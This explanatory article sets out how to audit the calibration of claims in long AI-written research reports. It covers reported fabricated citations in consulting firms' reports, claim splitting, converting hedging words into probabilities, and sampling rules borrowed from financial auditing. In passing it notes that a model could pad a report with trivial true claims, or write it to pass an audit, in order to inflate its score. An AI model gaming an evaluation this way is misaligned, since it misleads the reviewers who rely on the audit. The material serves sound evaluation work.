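# Auditing the stated confidence of many claims in a long AI-written report

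## Why a report's confidence cannot be checked one claim at a time

A long research report contains hundreds of statements and rarely presents them all as equally certain. Some carry a number ("80% likely"), others a word such as "probably", and many are flat assertions that a reader takes as close to certain. Auditing the report's stated confidence means testing whether these levels are right, for example whether the statements given as 80% likely turn out true about 80% of the time. An auditor can grade the statements only as a group, as one would grade a weather forecaster's predictions, whereas ordinary fact-checking can take them one at a time.

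Deep research agents are AI systems that search many sources and write a long cited report. When OpenAI launched one in 2025, it said a report would take five to thirty minutes. Futurism reported that OpenAI also admitted the tool often fails to convey uncertainty. Here, a claim is one statement in a report that can be true or false on its own. Its stated confidence is the probability that the report gives it, in numbers or in words that the auditor converts to numbers.

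### What investigators checked in the Deloitte and KPMG reports

In May 2025 the government of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador published a health workforce plan for which it had paid the consulting firm Deloitte nearly $1.6 million. That November The Independent, a local news outlet, reported in *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I.* that at least four citations in the 526-page document did not exist, or appeared not to. The reporters checked the citations largely by asking the people named in them. Martha MacLeod, a retired professor of nursing, replied that her team had never done the cost-effectiveness study that the plan attributed to it, and had never had the financial data for one. Gail Tomblin Murphy said that another paper bearing her name does not exist, and that she had worked with only three of its six other supposed authors.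 The reporters could not find a third paper through academic search engines or on the journal's website.

That third citation supported the claim that respiratory therapists in acute care reported more work and stress because of the pandemic, which The Independent itself called uncontroversial. So the reference is apparently fictitious, but the claim is probably true. Deloitte told Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, that AI had supported a small number of citations but had not written the report, and that the corrections left its findings intact. By that account, the plan is AI-assisted rather than AI-written. The province directed Deloitte to confirm the citations and the literature review, according to Brake (2026), in *Deloitte used AI in $1.6M government report*. The provincial accounting regulator concluded that it had no jurisdiction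 over the Deloitte company that signed the contract.

Better numbers exist for a report that KPMG, another of the "Big Four" accounting firms, published in October 2025 on how companies use agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks on its own) to serve their customers. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, checked all of the report's 45 citations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* (2026) counts five that accurately point to a real source, 28 that lead to a real source but have a paraphrased title or some invented component, and 12 that are too vague or flawed to match to any source.

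GPTZero then checked whether the 33 sources it could match supported the claims attached to them. It judged that 12 do, seven do in part and 14 do not. The accuracy of a citation was a poor guide to whether its source supported the claim. Only one of the five accurate citations fully supports its claim, compared with 11 of the 28 garbled ones. For example, KPMG cited a 2019 press release as evidence that a Japanese railway uses AI agents, but the press release never mentions AI. A reader who confirmed only that the references exist would have kept some citations that don't support their claims and rejected some that do.

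Neither grading shows whether a claim is true. Finding that out for KPMG's report meant asking the companies it described. UBS and Swiss Federal Railways both told the *Financial Times* that what KPMG had written about them was wrong, according to Engadget's *Report on the benefits of AI was reportedly full of AI hallucinations* (2026), and KPMG withdrew the report. TechRadar's *PwC left red-faced after being caught using AI hallucinations and fake citations* reports that GPTZero had documented similar faults at all of the Big Four by August 2026. Cawley's *Accenture accused of publishing major research full of AI hallucinations* (2026) reports that Accenture was accused in November of publishing as many as 15 fictitious citations and case studies.

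These investigations were designed to test citations, not confidence, though the KPMG findings bear on confidence indirectly. GPTZero estimated that around half of the claims behind the 45 citations were fake or misattributed, and KPMG had presented its case studies as plain fact. An author whose plain statements of fact are wrong half the time is too confident. But the estimate combines false claims with claims that only cite the wrong source, it covers a single section of the report, and GPTZero did not try to verify every claim. The estimate also doesn't show whether KPMG's firmer statements were true more often than its tentative ones, which readers would need to know to decide how far to rely on each. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a citation check also skips every claim without a citation and passes claims whose sources are outdated or disputed.

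### Calibration

A report is calibrated if, at each confidence level, the share of claims that are true matches the stated confidence. If a calibrated report states 50 claims at 80% confidence, about 40 of them are true. If only 30 were true, the report would be overconfident, and if 48 were true, it would be underconfident.

If an auditor checks just one of the 50 claims and finds it false, the auditor cannot tell whether the report's stated confidence was wrong, because a confidence of 80% leaves a 20% chance of this result. Suppose the rival hypothesis is that claims at this level are true only 60% of the time. A false claim has a probability of 40% under the rival and 20% under the stated figure, so the finding favours the rival by two to one, which is weak evidence. A true claim would have favoured the stated figure by four to three, which is weaker still. A single outcome can refute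 a stated confidence only if that confidence is 100% or 0%.

Over 50 claims the weak evidence multiplies. Say that the auditor checks them all and finds 30 true and 20 false. Each false claim doubles the odds in favour of the rival, and each true one reduces them by a quarter, so the combined evidence is

2^20 × 0.75^30 ≈ 187

to one in favour of 60%. Put the other way, if the claims really were true 80% of the time, a count of 30 or lower would come up about once in a thousand audits. The calculation assumes that the claims are true or false independently of one another, which claims drawn from the same faulty source are not.

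Even 50 checked claims give only a rough test. If claims marked "80%" are true exactly 80% of the time, between 35 and 45 of the 50 will be true in about 95% of audits. If they are true only 75% of the time, the average will be 37.5, which is well within that range, so an audit of 50 claims would usually miss the overconfidence.

Most work on AI calibration uses question answering, where every question has a reference answer. Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, argue that the same techniques are largely infeasible for long open-ended reports because nobody has definitive answers to compare the reports with. Their deep research agent breaks the writing into small answerable questions and attaches a confidence score to individual claims. But they describe the score as reflecting how well the evidence gathered so far supports a conclusion, not as a direct estimate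 of the probability that the conclusion is correct. A reader therefore has no grounds for assuming that claims scored 0.8 are correct 80% of the time. To check that, someone has to produce reference answers for at least a sample of the claims, which is most of the labour in an audit.

### Why a calibrated report can be full of errors

Accuracy is the share of claims that are true, and a report can have high accuracy and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a report makes 100 claims at 60% confidence and 60 are true. It has 40 errors but is perfectly calibrated. If a second report makes 100 claims at 99% confidence and 95 are true, it has only five errors but is overconfident, because at 99% confidence we would expect one.

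Which report is better depends on what the reader wants from it. The second is more accurate. But the first gives the reader reason to verify anything important before acting on it, while the second encourages the reader to skip that step, so the five errors go unnoticed. Yuan and colleagues give the example of an AI model that names Yuri Gagarin as the first person to walk on the Moon. A calibrated model may give the same wrong answer, but with low confidence, so a user who sees the low figure has a reason to look it up.

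For the same reason, counting a report's mistakes does not show whether it is calibrated. A 526-page report with four fictitious citations could be calibrated or badly overconfident. The Independent did not report how many citations it checked to find those four, so readers cannot even calculate an error rate.

### Why some claims stay out of reach

An auditor who tries to judge stated confidence by outcomes will soon find claims whose outcomes are unavailable. The check may be too expensive, there may be no answer yet, or the people and systems doing the checking may not be good enough. More money helps with the first problem but may not help at all with the other two.

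The most familiar obstacle is time. Verifying a single claim in a technical report can take hours, and a report may hold hundreds, as Huang and colleagues note. At two hours each, 400 claims would occupy one person for 800 hours, or 20 working weeks. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that checking becomes the bottleneck once writing is easy. One of their examples is a paper by The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes them up. The paper claimed an improvement in training efficiency, although the method had used 23% more computation. Independent evaluators needed hours to trace how the claim had arisen, which Rasheed and colleagues judge to be about as long as doing the research by hand. They propose that developers measure "audit effort", the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, over a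 representative sample. Sampling solves the problem when each check is feasible and only the total takes too long, but it does not help with a claim that would need, say, a new clinical trial to settle.

Other claims cannot be checked yet. Deloitte's plan for Newfoundland and Labrador projects the workforce in 21 health occupations over ten years and makes more than 100 recommendations, according to the Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's *Provincial Government Releases Health Human Resources Plan* (2025). Nobody can check a ten-year projection made in 2025 until the mid-2030s. It may never be clear whether a recommendation was good, because its worth depends partly on what would have happened without it. The provincial health department told Brake that the plan's long-term value lies in its forecasting model, which the false citations did not affect. The department may well be right,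 but a citation check could not have tested the model's accuracy.

Checkers can also misjudge claims that have an answer and that the auditor has the resources to check. Huang and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check claims from AI-written reports. The reports addressed research questions that the specialists had posed themselves, in fields where they had published. Among these claims, the researchers hid others whose truth they already knew. Working without assistance, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims lacked support, and most of those were genuine sentences with a planted error, so the figure mainly reflects how often a specialist caught a mistake. If checkers miss errors at a similar rate in an audit, an overconfident report can appear well calibrated.

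### A report of 400 claims

The later steps use an invented example in which a deep research agent has written a report containing 400 claims, each stated at one of three confidence levels. For 60 of the claims, an auditor could not now establish the truth at an affordable cost. The other 340 are the checkable claims.

| Stated confidence | Claims | True if calibrated | Not checkable now | Checkable now |
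|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 200 | 190 | 10 | 190 |
| 80% | 120 | 96 | 20 | 100 |
| 60% | 80 | 48 | 30 | 50 |
| All | 400 | 334 | 60 | 340 |

If the report is calibrated, the expected number of true claims is 334 out of 400, or 83.5%, which leaves 66 false. The number of true claims would vary by chance, but if the claims are independent, it would fall between about 320 and 348 in 95% of such reports.

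The total number of true claims is a poor test on its own. Suppose that 170 of the claims stated at 95% are true, along with 108 of those at 80% and 56 of those at 60%. The total is again 334, as expected from a calibrated report, but the stated confidence is wrong at every level. The claims stated at 95% are false 15% of the time instead of 5%, and those at 80% and 60% are true more often than stated. An auditor therefore has to check enough claims at each confidence level to compare the stated confidence with the share that are true.

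The 60 uncheckable claims are also unevenly spread across confidence levels. They make up 5% of the claims stated at 95% confidence and more than a third of those stated at 60%, as one would expect if forecasts and judgements are hedged more than dates and quantities. The checkable claims are therefore stated with more confidence on average. Even in a calibrated report, about 85% of them would be true, slightly more than in the whole report, assuming that checkable and uncheckable claims at each confidence level are true equally often.

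The auditor first lists the claims and the confidence attached to each, then decides how many to check and draws a sample. The auditor has the sampled claims checked, measuring how often the checkers err, and scores the stated confidence against the results. Finally, the auditor considers the claims that nobody can check yet, the errors that many claims share, and the possibility that the report's author wrote it to pass the audit.

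## Listing the claims and the confidence attached to each

An auditor needs a list of a report's claims to sample from, and reports rarely include one. A sentence may contain four facts, or a fact followed by a guess at its cause, with a "probably" that applies only to the guess. The auditor has to split the text into separate claims and give each one a single probability. Researchers call the splitting claim decomposition. They mostly use it to measure how much of an AI-written text is true, so an auditor of confidence has to work out separately how it affects calibration.

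### From sentences to claims

The auditor first selects the sentences that contain something checkable and sets aside advice, opinions and signposts. This step can exclude many sentences. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), annotators found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences in the final sample, which was drawn from answers by Microsoft's Copilot chatbot.

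The next step is to split sentences into separate claims. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" becomes one claim about each state. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that splitting has no natural stopping point, because the same sentence also implies that California exists.

A claim copied out of its paragraph often loses the context that made it clear, so the auditor has to restore that context. For "They will update the policy next year", the auditor has to specify who "they" are, which policy and which year. The auditor then removes duplicates, which are common because a report's summary repeats its body. The two versions may differ in confidence, as when the summary states flatly what the body hedges. It is best to keep one entry and note both levels. If only one can count, the summary's is the better choice, since many readers read only the summary.

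Last, the auditor records which claims depend on which others. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, includes a prompt for doing this with a language model. For each conclusion, the model lists the claims offered as premises and marks whether each one is necessary to the conclusion or only contributes to it. The model is instructed not to link two claims just because they appear close together. The resulting map shows the structure of the report's argument, but not whether the argument is sound. The auditor needs the map later because one false premise can undermine several conclusions.

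Suppose a first pass over the invented report gives 471 entries. The auditor removes 52 repeats and 19 trivial statements, which leaves the 400 claims.

### How the methods developed

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) set the pattern that most later work follows. They had AI models write biographies, broke each one into "atomic facts" (short sentences that each convey one piece of information) and calculated the share that Wikipedia supported, which was 58% for ChatGPT. Whole sentences were too coarse to score because a ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones. The score gives every fact equal weight. It also assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, which is reasonable for biographies but not for a report full of forecasts and judgements.

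In 2024 Wei and colleagues extended the method to other subjects with SAFE, which checks claims against Google Search. SAFE adds a step that rewrites vague references and another that discards claims irrelevant to the question. Song, Kim and Iyyer examined SAFE's output in *VERISCORE* (2024) and found that it still tries to extract everything. Its claims included "3.2 is a number", and it split one description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first being that Longwood House is a place. The relevance step also discarded some claims worth checking.

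Song and colleagues' own method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, which they define as descriptions of a single event or state with any details, such as time or place, needed to identify it. The extracting model also sees up to three preceding sentences and one following sentence so that it can replace pronouns. Human raters compared the two methods' lists 360 times and preferred SAFE's only 26 times. VeriScore is still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs it with GPT-5 as its main measure of factuality.

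Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's 2025 method, adds a test for ambiguity. For example, a sentence might credit AI with progress in renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two named companies. If the surrounding text doesn't make clear whether both companies did both things or each did one, Claimify extracts nothing. It may put words it adds from the context in square brackets, so an auditor can see what the report itself did not say.

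The methods they compared produced very different results. VeriScore captured 56% of the checkable pieces of information in the Copilot answers and Claimify captured 88%. DnD, a prompt from *DnDScore* (2024) that splits sentences and restores context in one step, captured 92%. But DnD also extracted claims from nearly all the sentences in which the annotators had found none, and 11% of its claims did not follow from the text, compared with 1% for Claimify. All the methods ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the percentages would probably differ today.

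Omissions may harm a confidence audit more than readers would expect from the totals. If a method tends to skip complicated statements, and those statements are hedged more than dates and names, the list will contain too few hedged claims.

### One paragraph with two error rates

Suppose that the 400-claim report contains this paragraph about an invented city:

> Port Arden opened a 14-kilometre tram line with 22 stops in May 2016. It carried 4.1 million passengers in 2019, more than any other tram line outside the capital. Car traffic in the centre fell by 9% over those three years, probably because the tram replaced two slow bus routes.

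The paragraph gives the wrong number of stops (the line has 19) and the wrong cause for the fall in traffic (the council closed the main street to cars). A coarse list treats each sentence as one claim. A fine list splits the first sentence into five claims (the tram line's existence, its length, its number of stops, the month and the year), the second into two (the passenger count and the comparison) and the third into five (traffic fell, it fell by 9%, the tram replaced two bus routes, the routes were slow, and the replacement caused the fall).

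| Sentence | Verdict as one claim | Claims when split finely | False when split finely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the line | False | 5 | 1 |
| Passengers | True | 2 | 0 |
| Car traffic | False | 5 | 1 |
| Error rate | 2 of 3 (67%) | 12 | 2 of 12 (17%) |

The text and the facts are the same, but one error rate is four times the other. If the fine list had left out the causal claim, as some methods do, its error rate would have been 1 in 11, or 9%.

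Real texts show the same sensitivity, though usually less of it. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran several splitting methods over one set of biographies by GPT-4. The average number of claims per biography ranged from 36 to 78, depending on the method. Among the methods that prompted a language model, the share of claims that Wikipedia supported ranged from 51% to 56%. The method that split most finely gave the lowest figure, so finer splitting does not always raise the share of supported claims. A method based on grammatical parsing gave only 36%, partly because it made mistakes such as turning a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil". Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing every extracted claim with its original sentence and discarding those that the sentence does not support, so that the author is not blamed for the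 splitter's errors.

People and machines also split differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT arrived at different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences.

The choice affects measured calibration too. The first sentence about Port Arden gives four details: length, stops, month and year. Suppose that a calibrated author holds each at 95% and that they are independent. All four will be true only

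0.95^4 ≈ 81%

of the time. An auditor who records the whole sentence as one claim at 95% will therefore find overconfidence of 14 percentage points where there is none.

Copying the probability of a joint claim onto each of its parts makes the author look underconfident. Suppose a report gives an 80% chance that the line will both reach the airport and open on time. If the two outcomes are independent and equally likely, each has a probability of √0.8, or about 89%, so listing each at 80% would be too low.

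A workable rule is to split a sentence wherever the confidence changes. In the third sentence, "probably" applies to the cause of the fall in traffic but not to the fall itself, so the two need separate entries even on a coarse list. The auditor should choose the rule before checking any claims, and could recalculate the result with a different split to see whether the conclusion still holds.

### What splitting loses or adds

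Qualifiers are easy to lose when claims are extracted from a text. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supported government regulation. Without that context, the claim "John Smith supports government regulations" may look false to a checker who finds that Smith opposes regulating AI. To measure the effect, the researchers wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. Missing context changed the verdict for 11% to 14% of the claims, depending on the extraction method and the search engine. Changes at that rate would spoil a test of claims stated at 95% confidence, since only about 5% of those claims should be false.

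If a claim keeps all its qualifiers, an error in one makes the whole claim false. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments", which would fail as a single claim even if only the year were wrong. The paper's method keeps the qualifiers attached to a core statement but scores the core and each qualifier separately, so this sentence could score two out of three. With each of the five models tested, the method's scores on biographies were closer on average to human ratings than those of VeriScore or a method that splits text into bare triples. Partial credit suits a measure of accuracy, but a stated probability has to be checked against an outcome of true or false, so an auditor of confidence would still have to decide which units the probability covers.

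In *Molecular Facts*, Gunjal and Durrett (2024) describe a compromise in which each claim gets just enough context to stand alone.

Including trivial claims in the list can hide overconfidence. If a report makes 100 substantial claims at 95% confidence and 85 are true, its accuracy is ten percentage points below its stated confidence. Adding 100 trivial claims, all true and also listed at 95%, raises the share of true claims to 185 out of 200, or 92.5%. The gap shrinks to 2.5 points, although the substantial claims are no more reliable. *Core* (2024) proposes counting only claims that are informative and unique, partly because a model could otherwise pad its text to raise its score.

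The most serious loss when a report is split into claims is the loss of inferences. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) lists the omission of causal, comparative and contrastive relationships among its splitting errors. The Port Arden paragraph concludes, falsely, that the tram reduced traffic. A list that records the tram, the bus routes and the fall in traffic, but not the link between them, contains only true statements and omits the false conclusion. Song and colleagues found that long answers are full of assertions that cannot be reduced to atomic facts without losing critical context. One of their examples is the assertion that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct.

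Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, exploited this weakness by rearranging truthful statements into deceptive stories, for instance so that events seem to happen in a different order. Automatic evaluators, including those that check facts one by one, scored below 65% at telling these stories from honest ones, where guessing would score 50%. An auditor should therefore list each inference as a separate claim, with the confidence that the report gives to the inference rather than to its premises.

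### Why some auditors keep whole sentences

Because every split can introduce an error, some researchers judge whole sentences, as Huang and colleagues do in *DeepFact*. Whether splitting makes claims easier to check, which was the reason for doing it, depends on the checker. On claims from Wikipedia, Hu and colleagues found that splitting by FActScore's method raised a weak checker's accuracy from 55% to 57% but cut a stronger one's from 80% to 71%. On longer texts, a third checker, GPT-4o-mini, gained two points with VeriScore's splitting and lost seven with FActScore's. Hu and colleagues' explanation is that each extra claim adds noise, and that simpler claims help a good checker less than a weak one.

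Other studies also found that splitting claims does not reliably help. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting left GPT-4's accuracy almost unchanged, at two to four times the cost. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped only when each part came with evidence matched to it. When every part came with the evidence collected for the whole claim, splitting didn't help and sometimes did harm.

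*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that splits a sentence for checking only when necessary. It first maps the entities in the sentence and the factual links between them. If the map is compact and connected, a language model checks the whole sentence at once. If the map is spread out or in separate pieces, the model checks each link individually, with the full sentence as context, and searches again for any it could not settle. The method had the best average score across the five groups of models tested.

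These results concern the accuracy of verdicts. An auditor of confidence has another reason to split sentences, because a sentence that states one claim flatly and hedges another has no single stated confidence. When one level of confidence covers the whole sentence, it often makes sense to treat the sentence as one unit and note how many separate facts it contains.

### Converting words into probabilities

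Some reports define the words they use to express confidence. In the invented report, a key at the front gives "probably" as 80% and "perhaps" as 60%, so the auditor copies those figures. Without a key, the auditor has to choose a scale, and official scales differ. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has one, and US intelligence agencies use another, set out in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203).

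| Expression | IPCC | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (IPCC), almost certain (ICD 203) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (IPCC), roughly even chance (ICD 203) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so a "very likely" outcome is also "likely", whereas the intelligence ranges meet only at their edges. Suppose a report calls 100 claims "likely" and 70 are true. The report is almost perfectly calibrated if "likely" is scored as 67.5%, the midpoint of the intelligence range, but clearly overconfident if it is scored as 83%, the midpoint of the IPCC range. If 95 were true, the report would be underconfident by the intelligence scale but consistent with the IPCC's.

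Readers who have not seen either scale assign their own probabilities to these phrases. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) collects figures from several decades of experiments. In a 1967 study by Lichtenstein and Newman, people put "likely" at 72% on average. In Beyth-Marom's 1982 study, the middle half of the answers ranged from 55% to 85%. Across studies, "very likely" averages about 85%, within the intelligence range but below the IPCC's. A climate report that uses the phrase correctly may therefore leave an ordinary reader less sure than its authors.

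The meaning of an expression also depends on context. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people took the same expression to mean a higher probability when it described a common event rather than a rare one, and when the consequences were severe, even with the event's frequency held constant. Any fixed table for converting expressions to probabilities is therefore an approximation, but it can still be useful for an audit because it treats every claim alike and another auditor can repeat the conversion.

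Using a language model to convert the hedges to numbers is quicker but can introduce bias. Earlier work described in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that models interpret these words roughly as people do, but give the same word a higher number when they rate the accompanying statement as true. People do this too, though much less. In an audit, this bias would raise the recorded confidence of true claims and lower that of false ones wherever the model classifies them correctly, so the report's confidence would appear to separate true claims from false ones better than it does. The auditor can avoid this by showing the model only the hedge, or by using a fixed table, such as the meta-analysis averages for 35 expressions used in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025).

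### Claims with no hedge

Most scales don't cover plain assertions, which may be the most common kind of claim in a report. The simplest choice is to treat each one as nearly certain, but the exact figure matters. In the invented report, the 200 claims at 95% are all plain assertions, and the auditor chose that figure. If ten are false, the report is perfectly calibrated at this level. If the auditor had chosen 99%, only two errors would be expected, and the same ten would show serious overconfidence. The auditor should choose the figure before seeing any results, and should probably also report the results for at least one other figure.

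An auditor can also ask the AI author afterwards for a probability on each claim. These probabilities carry information. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that, for some models, asking directly works better than using the probabilities the model assigns to its own words, but it treats each answer as one noisy observation. A more basic problem for an audit is that the report's readers never saw these numbers. If the model gives 70% to a claim the report stated flatly, the 70% may be well calibrated even though the report misled its readers. The answers are better used to test separately whether the report left out doubts the model could have expressed.

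The remaining choice is to estimate what a reader would believe after reading the claim. This best fits the audit's purpose, because readers act on their impression of a report's confidence. It also takes the most work, because it requires readers or a convincing simulation of them.

### Linguistic calibration

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines calibration by the forecasts people make after reading a text. The reader is later asked a related question and gives each possible answer a probability. A doctor, for example, might read an AI-written clinical note and then put 80% on one diagnosis and 20% on another. The model is linguistically calibrated for that reader if the reader's forecasts are calibrated, meaning that about 40% of the answers given a 40% probability are right, and likewise for other probabilities. This definition doesn't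 require a table that converts words like "probably" into numbers, or a special rule for plain assertions, because the reader has already interpreted both.

They trained a model to meet this definition in two stages, starting from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023. In the first stage, they had it write many paragraphs in answer to the same request. A stronger model then merged these into one paragraph that stated confidence in each claim according to how often it had appeared. If nine paragraphs in ten named the same band as the answer, the summary would express about 90% confidence in it. Training on these summaries taught the model to write hedged prose.

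In the second stage the model wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader used it to forecast the answer to a related question, and the model received a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that the reader gave to the right answer. This is a proper scoring rule, meaning that the expected reward is highest when the forecast matches the true probability. Suppose there are two possible answers and the model's preferred one is right 60% of the time. Wording that leads the reader to 60% earns an average of

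0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 ≈ −0.67

while wording that leads the reader to 90% earns about −0.98. Exaggeration therefore costs the model reward on average.

The trained model gave readers much better calibrated forecasts than a version trained only for factual accuracy, and was at least as accurate. This held for human readers on trivia questions and for simulated readers on science and medicine questions, which the training had not covered. The model's calibration was comparable to that of versions of GPT-4, which were far more accurate.

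Band and colleagues then tested individual claims in biographies, where the trained model again did better. Part of its gain in accuracy came from making vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. For this test they went back to splitting the text as FActScore does and using a short list of phrases to convert hedges, so their reader-based definition did not remove the need for either step. They also told readers in the question-answering tests to ignore what they already knew. A specialist who brings outside knowledge to a report would form different forecasts, so the same text could be calibrated for one reader and not for another.

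*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) measures that variation by representing a statement's confidence as a distribution across readers, with an average and a measure of how closely they agree. Its method then rewrites a model's finished text so that the wording better matches the text's accuracy. The paper still describes calibration in language as "largely unsolved".

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* describes LoVeC, a 2025 method that uses reinforcement learning to make a model add a confidence score to each statement as it writes. An auditor would then not have to convert words into numbers, but would still have to decide what each score covers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that several newer methods also reward stated confidence with proper scoring rules.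 But these methods rely on confidence values that the model itself produces during training. If a model almost always writes "90%", training would have little chance to reward a lower figure, even where a lower figure would be right.

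## Choosing how many claims to check, and which

Checking all 340 checkable claims in the invented report would take one person 17 working weeks, so the auditor checks a sample and estimates the rest. Financial auditors face the same problem with a company's invoices, and most of the rules regulators have written for dealing with it also apply to claims. The main difference is that a company's accounts should contain no serious errors, whereas a calibrated report should contain a predictable number of false claims.

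### What auditing standards require of a sample

The international standard on audit sampling is ISA 530. British auditors follow the FRC's version, *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), and auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the PCAOB's *AS 2315*. Neither standard sets a sample size. The auditor must choose one large enough to make sampling risk acceptably low. Sampling risk is the risk that the sample leads to a different conclusion than checking every item would. Every item must have a chance of selection, and the auditor must use the errors found in the sample to estimate the errors in the full set of items it came from. In August 2026 the IAASB (2026), which writes the international standards, proposed revisions to three related standards but not to ISA 530.

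Many reviewers prefer to read through a report and check the claims that look doubtful, but the results apply only to the claims they check. Financial auditors may also choose items this way, with the same limit on their results, under the US Government Accountability Office's audit manual (GAO, 2026). If a reviewer checks the 20 most suspicious claims and finds eight false, the report has at least eight errors, but the reviewer has learned almost nothing about the other 320 checkable claims.

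A sample drawn from a list can't reveal what the list is missing. In an example from AS 2315, a company has left some debts out of its accounts, and an auditor would never discover them by sampling the recorded debts. Likewise, an auditor who suspects that the extraction step dropped some claims has to sample the sentences that yielded none. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove more generally, in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, that however many selected items an auditor checks, the results put no useful limit on what the selection missed.

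ISA 530 requires financial auditors to count a selected item as an error if they cannot examine it, for instance because the company has lost the receipt. This is sensible when the company is responsible for keeping receipts, but the rule needs changing for claims. A claim may be true even though its source has gone offline, and counting it as false would make the report look overconfident. The auditor could instead calculate the result twice, once with such claims counted as true and once as false. Replacing them with easier claims would be worse, because claims that are hard to check may also be false more often.

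### What a clean sample shows

In attribute sampling, the auditor classes each selected item as right or wrong and estimates the share that are wrong. In an example from AS 2315, the auditor will tolerate an error rate of 5%. If a sample of 60 items contains no errors, the auditor may conclude that the risk of the true rate being above 5% is acceptably low. If it contains two or more, the auditor may conclude that the risk is too high.

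The figure of 60 comes from a short calculation. If a share p of the claims are false, a randomly chosen claim is true with probability 1 − p, and 60 independent ones are all true with probability (1 − p)^60. The auditor looks for the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^60 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If more than 4.9% of claims were false, fewer than one in 20 samples of 60 claims would contain no false ones. An auditor who checks 60 claims and finds none false can therefore state, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is no higher than 4.9%. When no false claims are found, dividing three by the number of checks approximates this limit. It gives 10% for 30 checks (the exact figure is 9.5%) and 1% for 300. One error in 60 checks raises the limit to 7.7%, and three raise it to 12.4%.

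AS 2315 notes that the size of the population has almost no effect on the sample needed, unless the population is very small. The number of claims in a report is often that small. The invented report has 190 checkable claims at 95% confidence, so a sample of 60 covers almost a third of them. If eight of the 190 were false, the chance that all eight were among the 130 unchecked claims would be 4.5%. With seven it would be 6.7%. A clean sample therefore limits the number of false claims to seven, or 3.7% of the 190. The 4.9% limit still applies when judging how often the same author would be wrong at this confidence level in other reports.

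In an audit of confidence, however, a sample with no errors would suggest that the report was underconfident. In a calibrated report, about three of every 60 claims stated at 95% should be false, and fewer than 5% of audits of 60 such claims would find no errors. Applied unchanged, the test in AS 2315 would reject a perfectly calibrated set of these claims about four times in five, because two or more errors would turn up that often. The auditor of confidence can use the same arithmetic but has to look for too few errors as well as too many.

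### Checking important claims more often

Attribute sampling treats a $10 invoice and a $10 million invoice alike. In monetary-unit sampling, the auditor selects individual dollars and examines the invoice each dollar belongs to, so a $10,000 invoice is ten times as likely to be selected as a $1,000 one. Auditors often list the invoices and select dollars at a regular interval from a random starting point. An invoice larger than the interval is certain to be selected. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which covers audits of several European Union funds, normally requires auditors using this method to examine every item above the interval.

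The auditor must then correct for the unequal chances of selection. In a GAO example with an interval of $300,000, a $50,000 error in a $500,000 item counts as $50,000, because the item was certain to be selected and represents only itself. A $100 error in a $1,000 item counts as $30,000, because the item is wrong by 10% and represents the whole interval.

Claims have no dollar value, but some matter more than others to the report's conclusion. Before checking anything, the auditor can assign points to each claim using the map of which claims depend on which. Suppose that 40 of the 340 checkable claims are necessary to the main conclusion and get five points each, while the other 300 get one point each, for a total of 500. To make 100 checks, the auditor checks the claim at every fifth point, which selects all 40 important claims and 60 of the other 300.

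Now suppose that two of the 40 important claims are false and nine of the 60 others. Each false claim counts as one divided by its chance of selection:

2 × 1 + 9 × 5 = 47 false claims, or 13.8% of 340

The auditor can also estimate the share of the report's importance that false claims carry. The two important false claims carry ten points together and the 45 others carry one each, which makes 55 points out of 500, or 11%. This equals the raw share of false claims in the sample, as expected when the chance of selection is proportional to importance. Readers who care about the main conclusion will want the 11%. To compare confidence with accuracy, the auditor needs the unweighted estimate, calculated separately at each confidence level.

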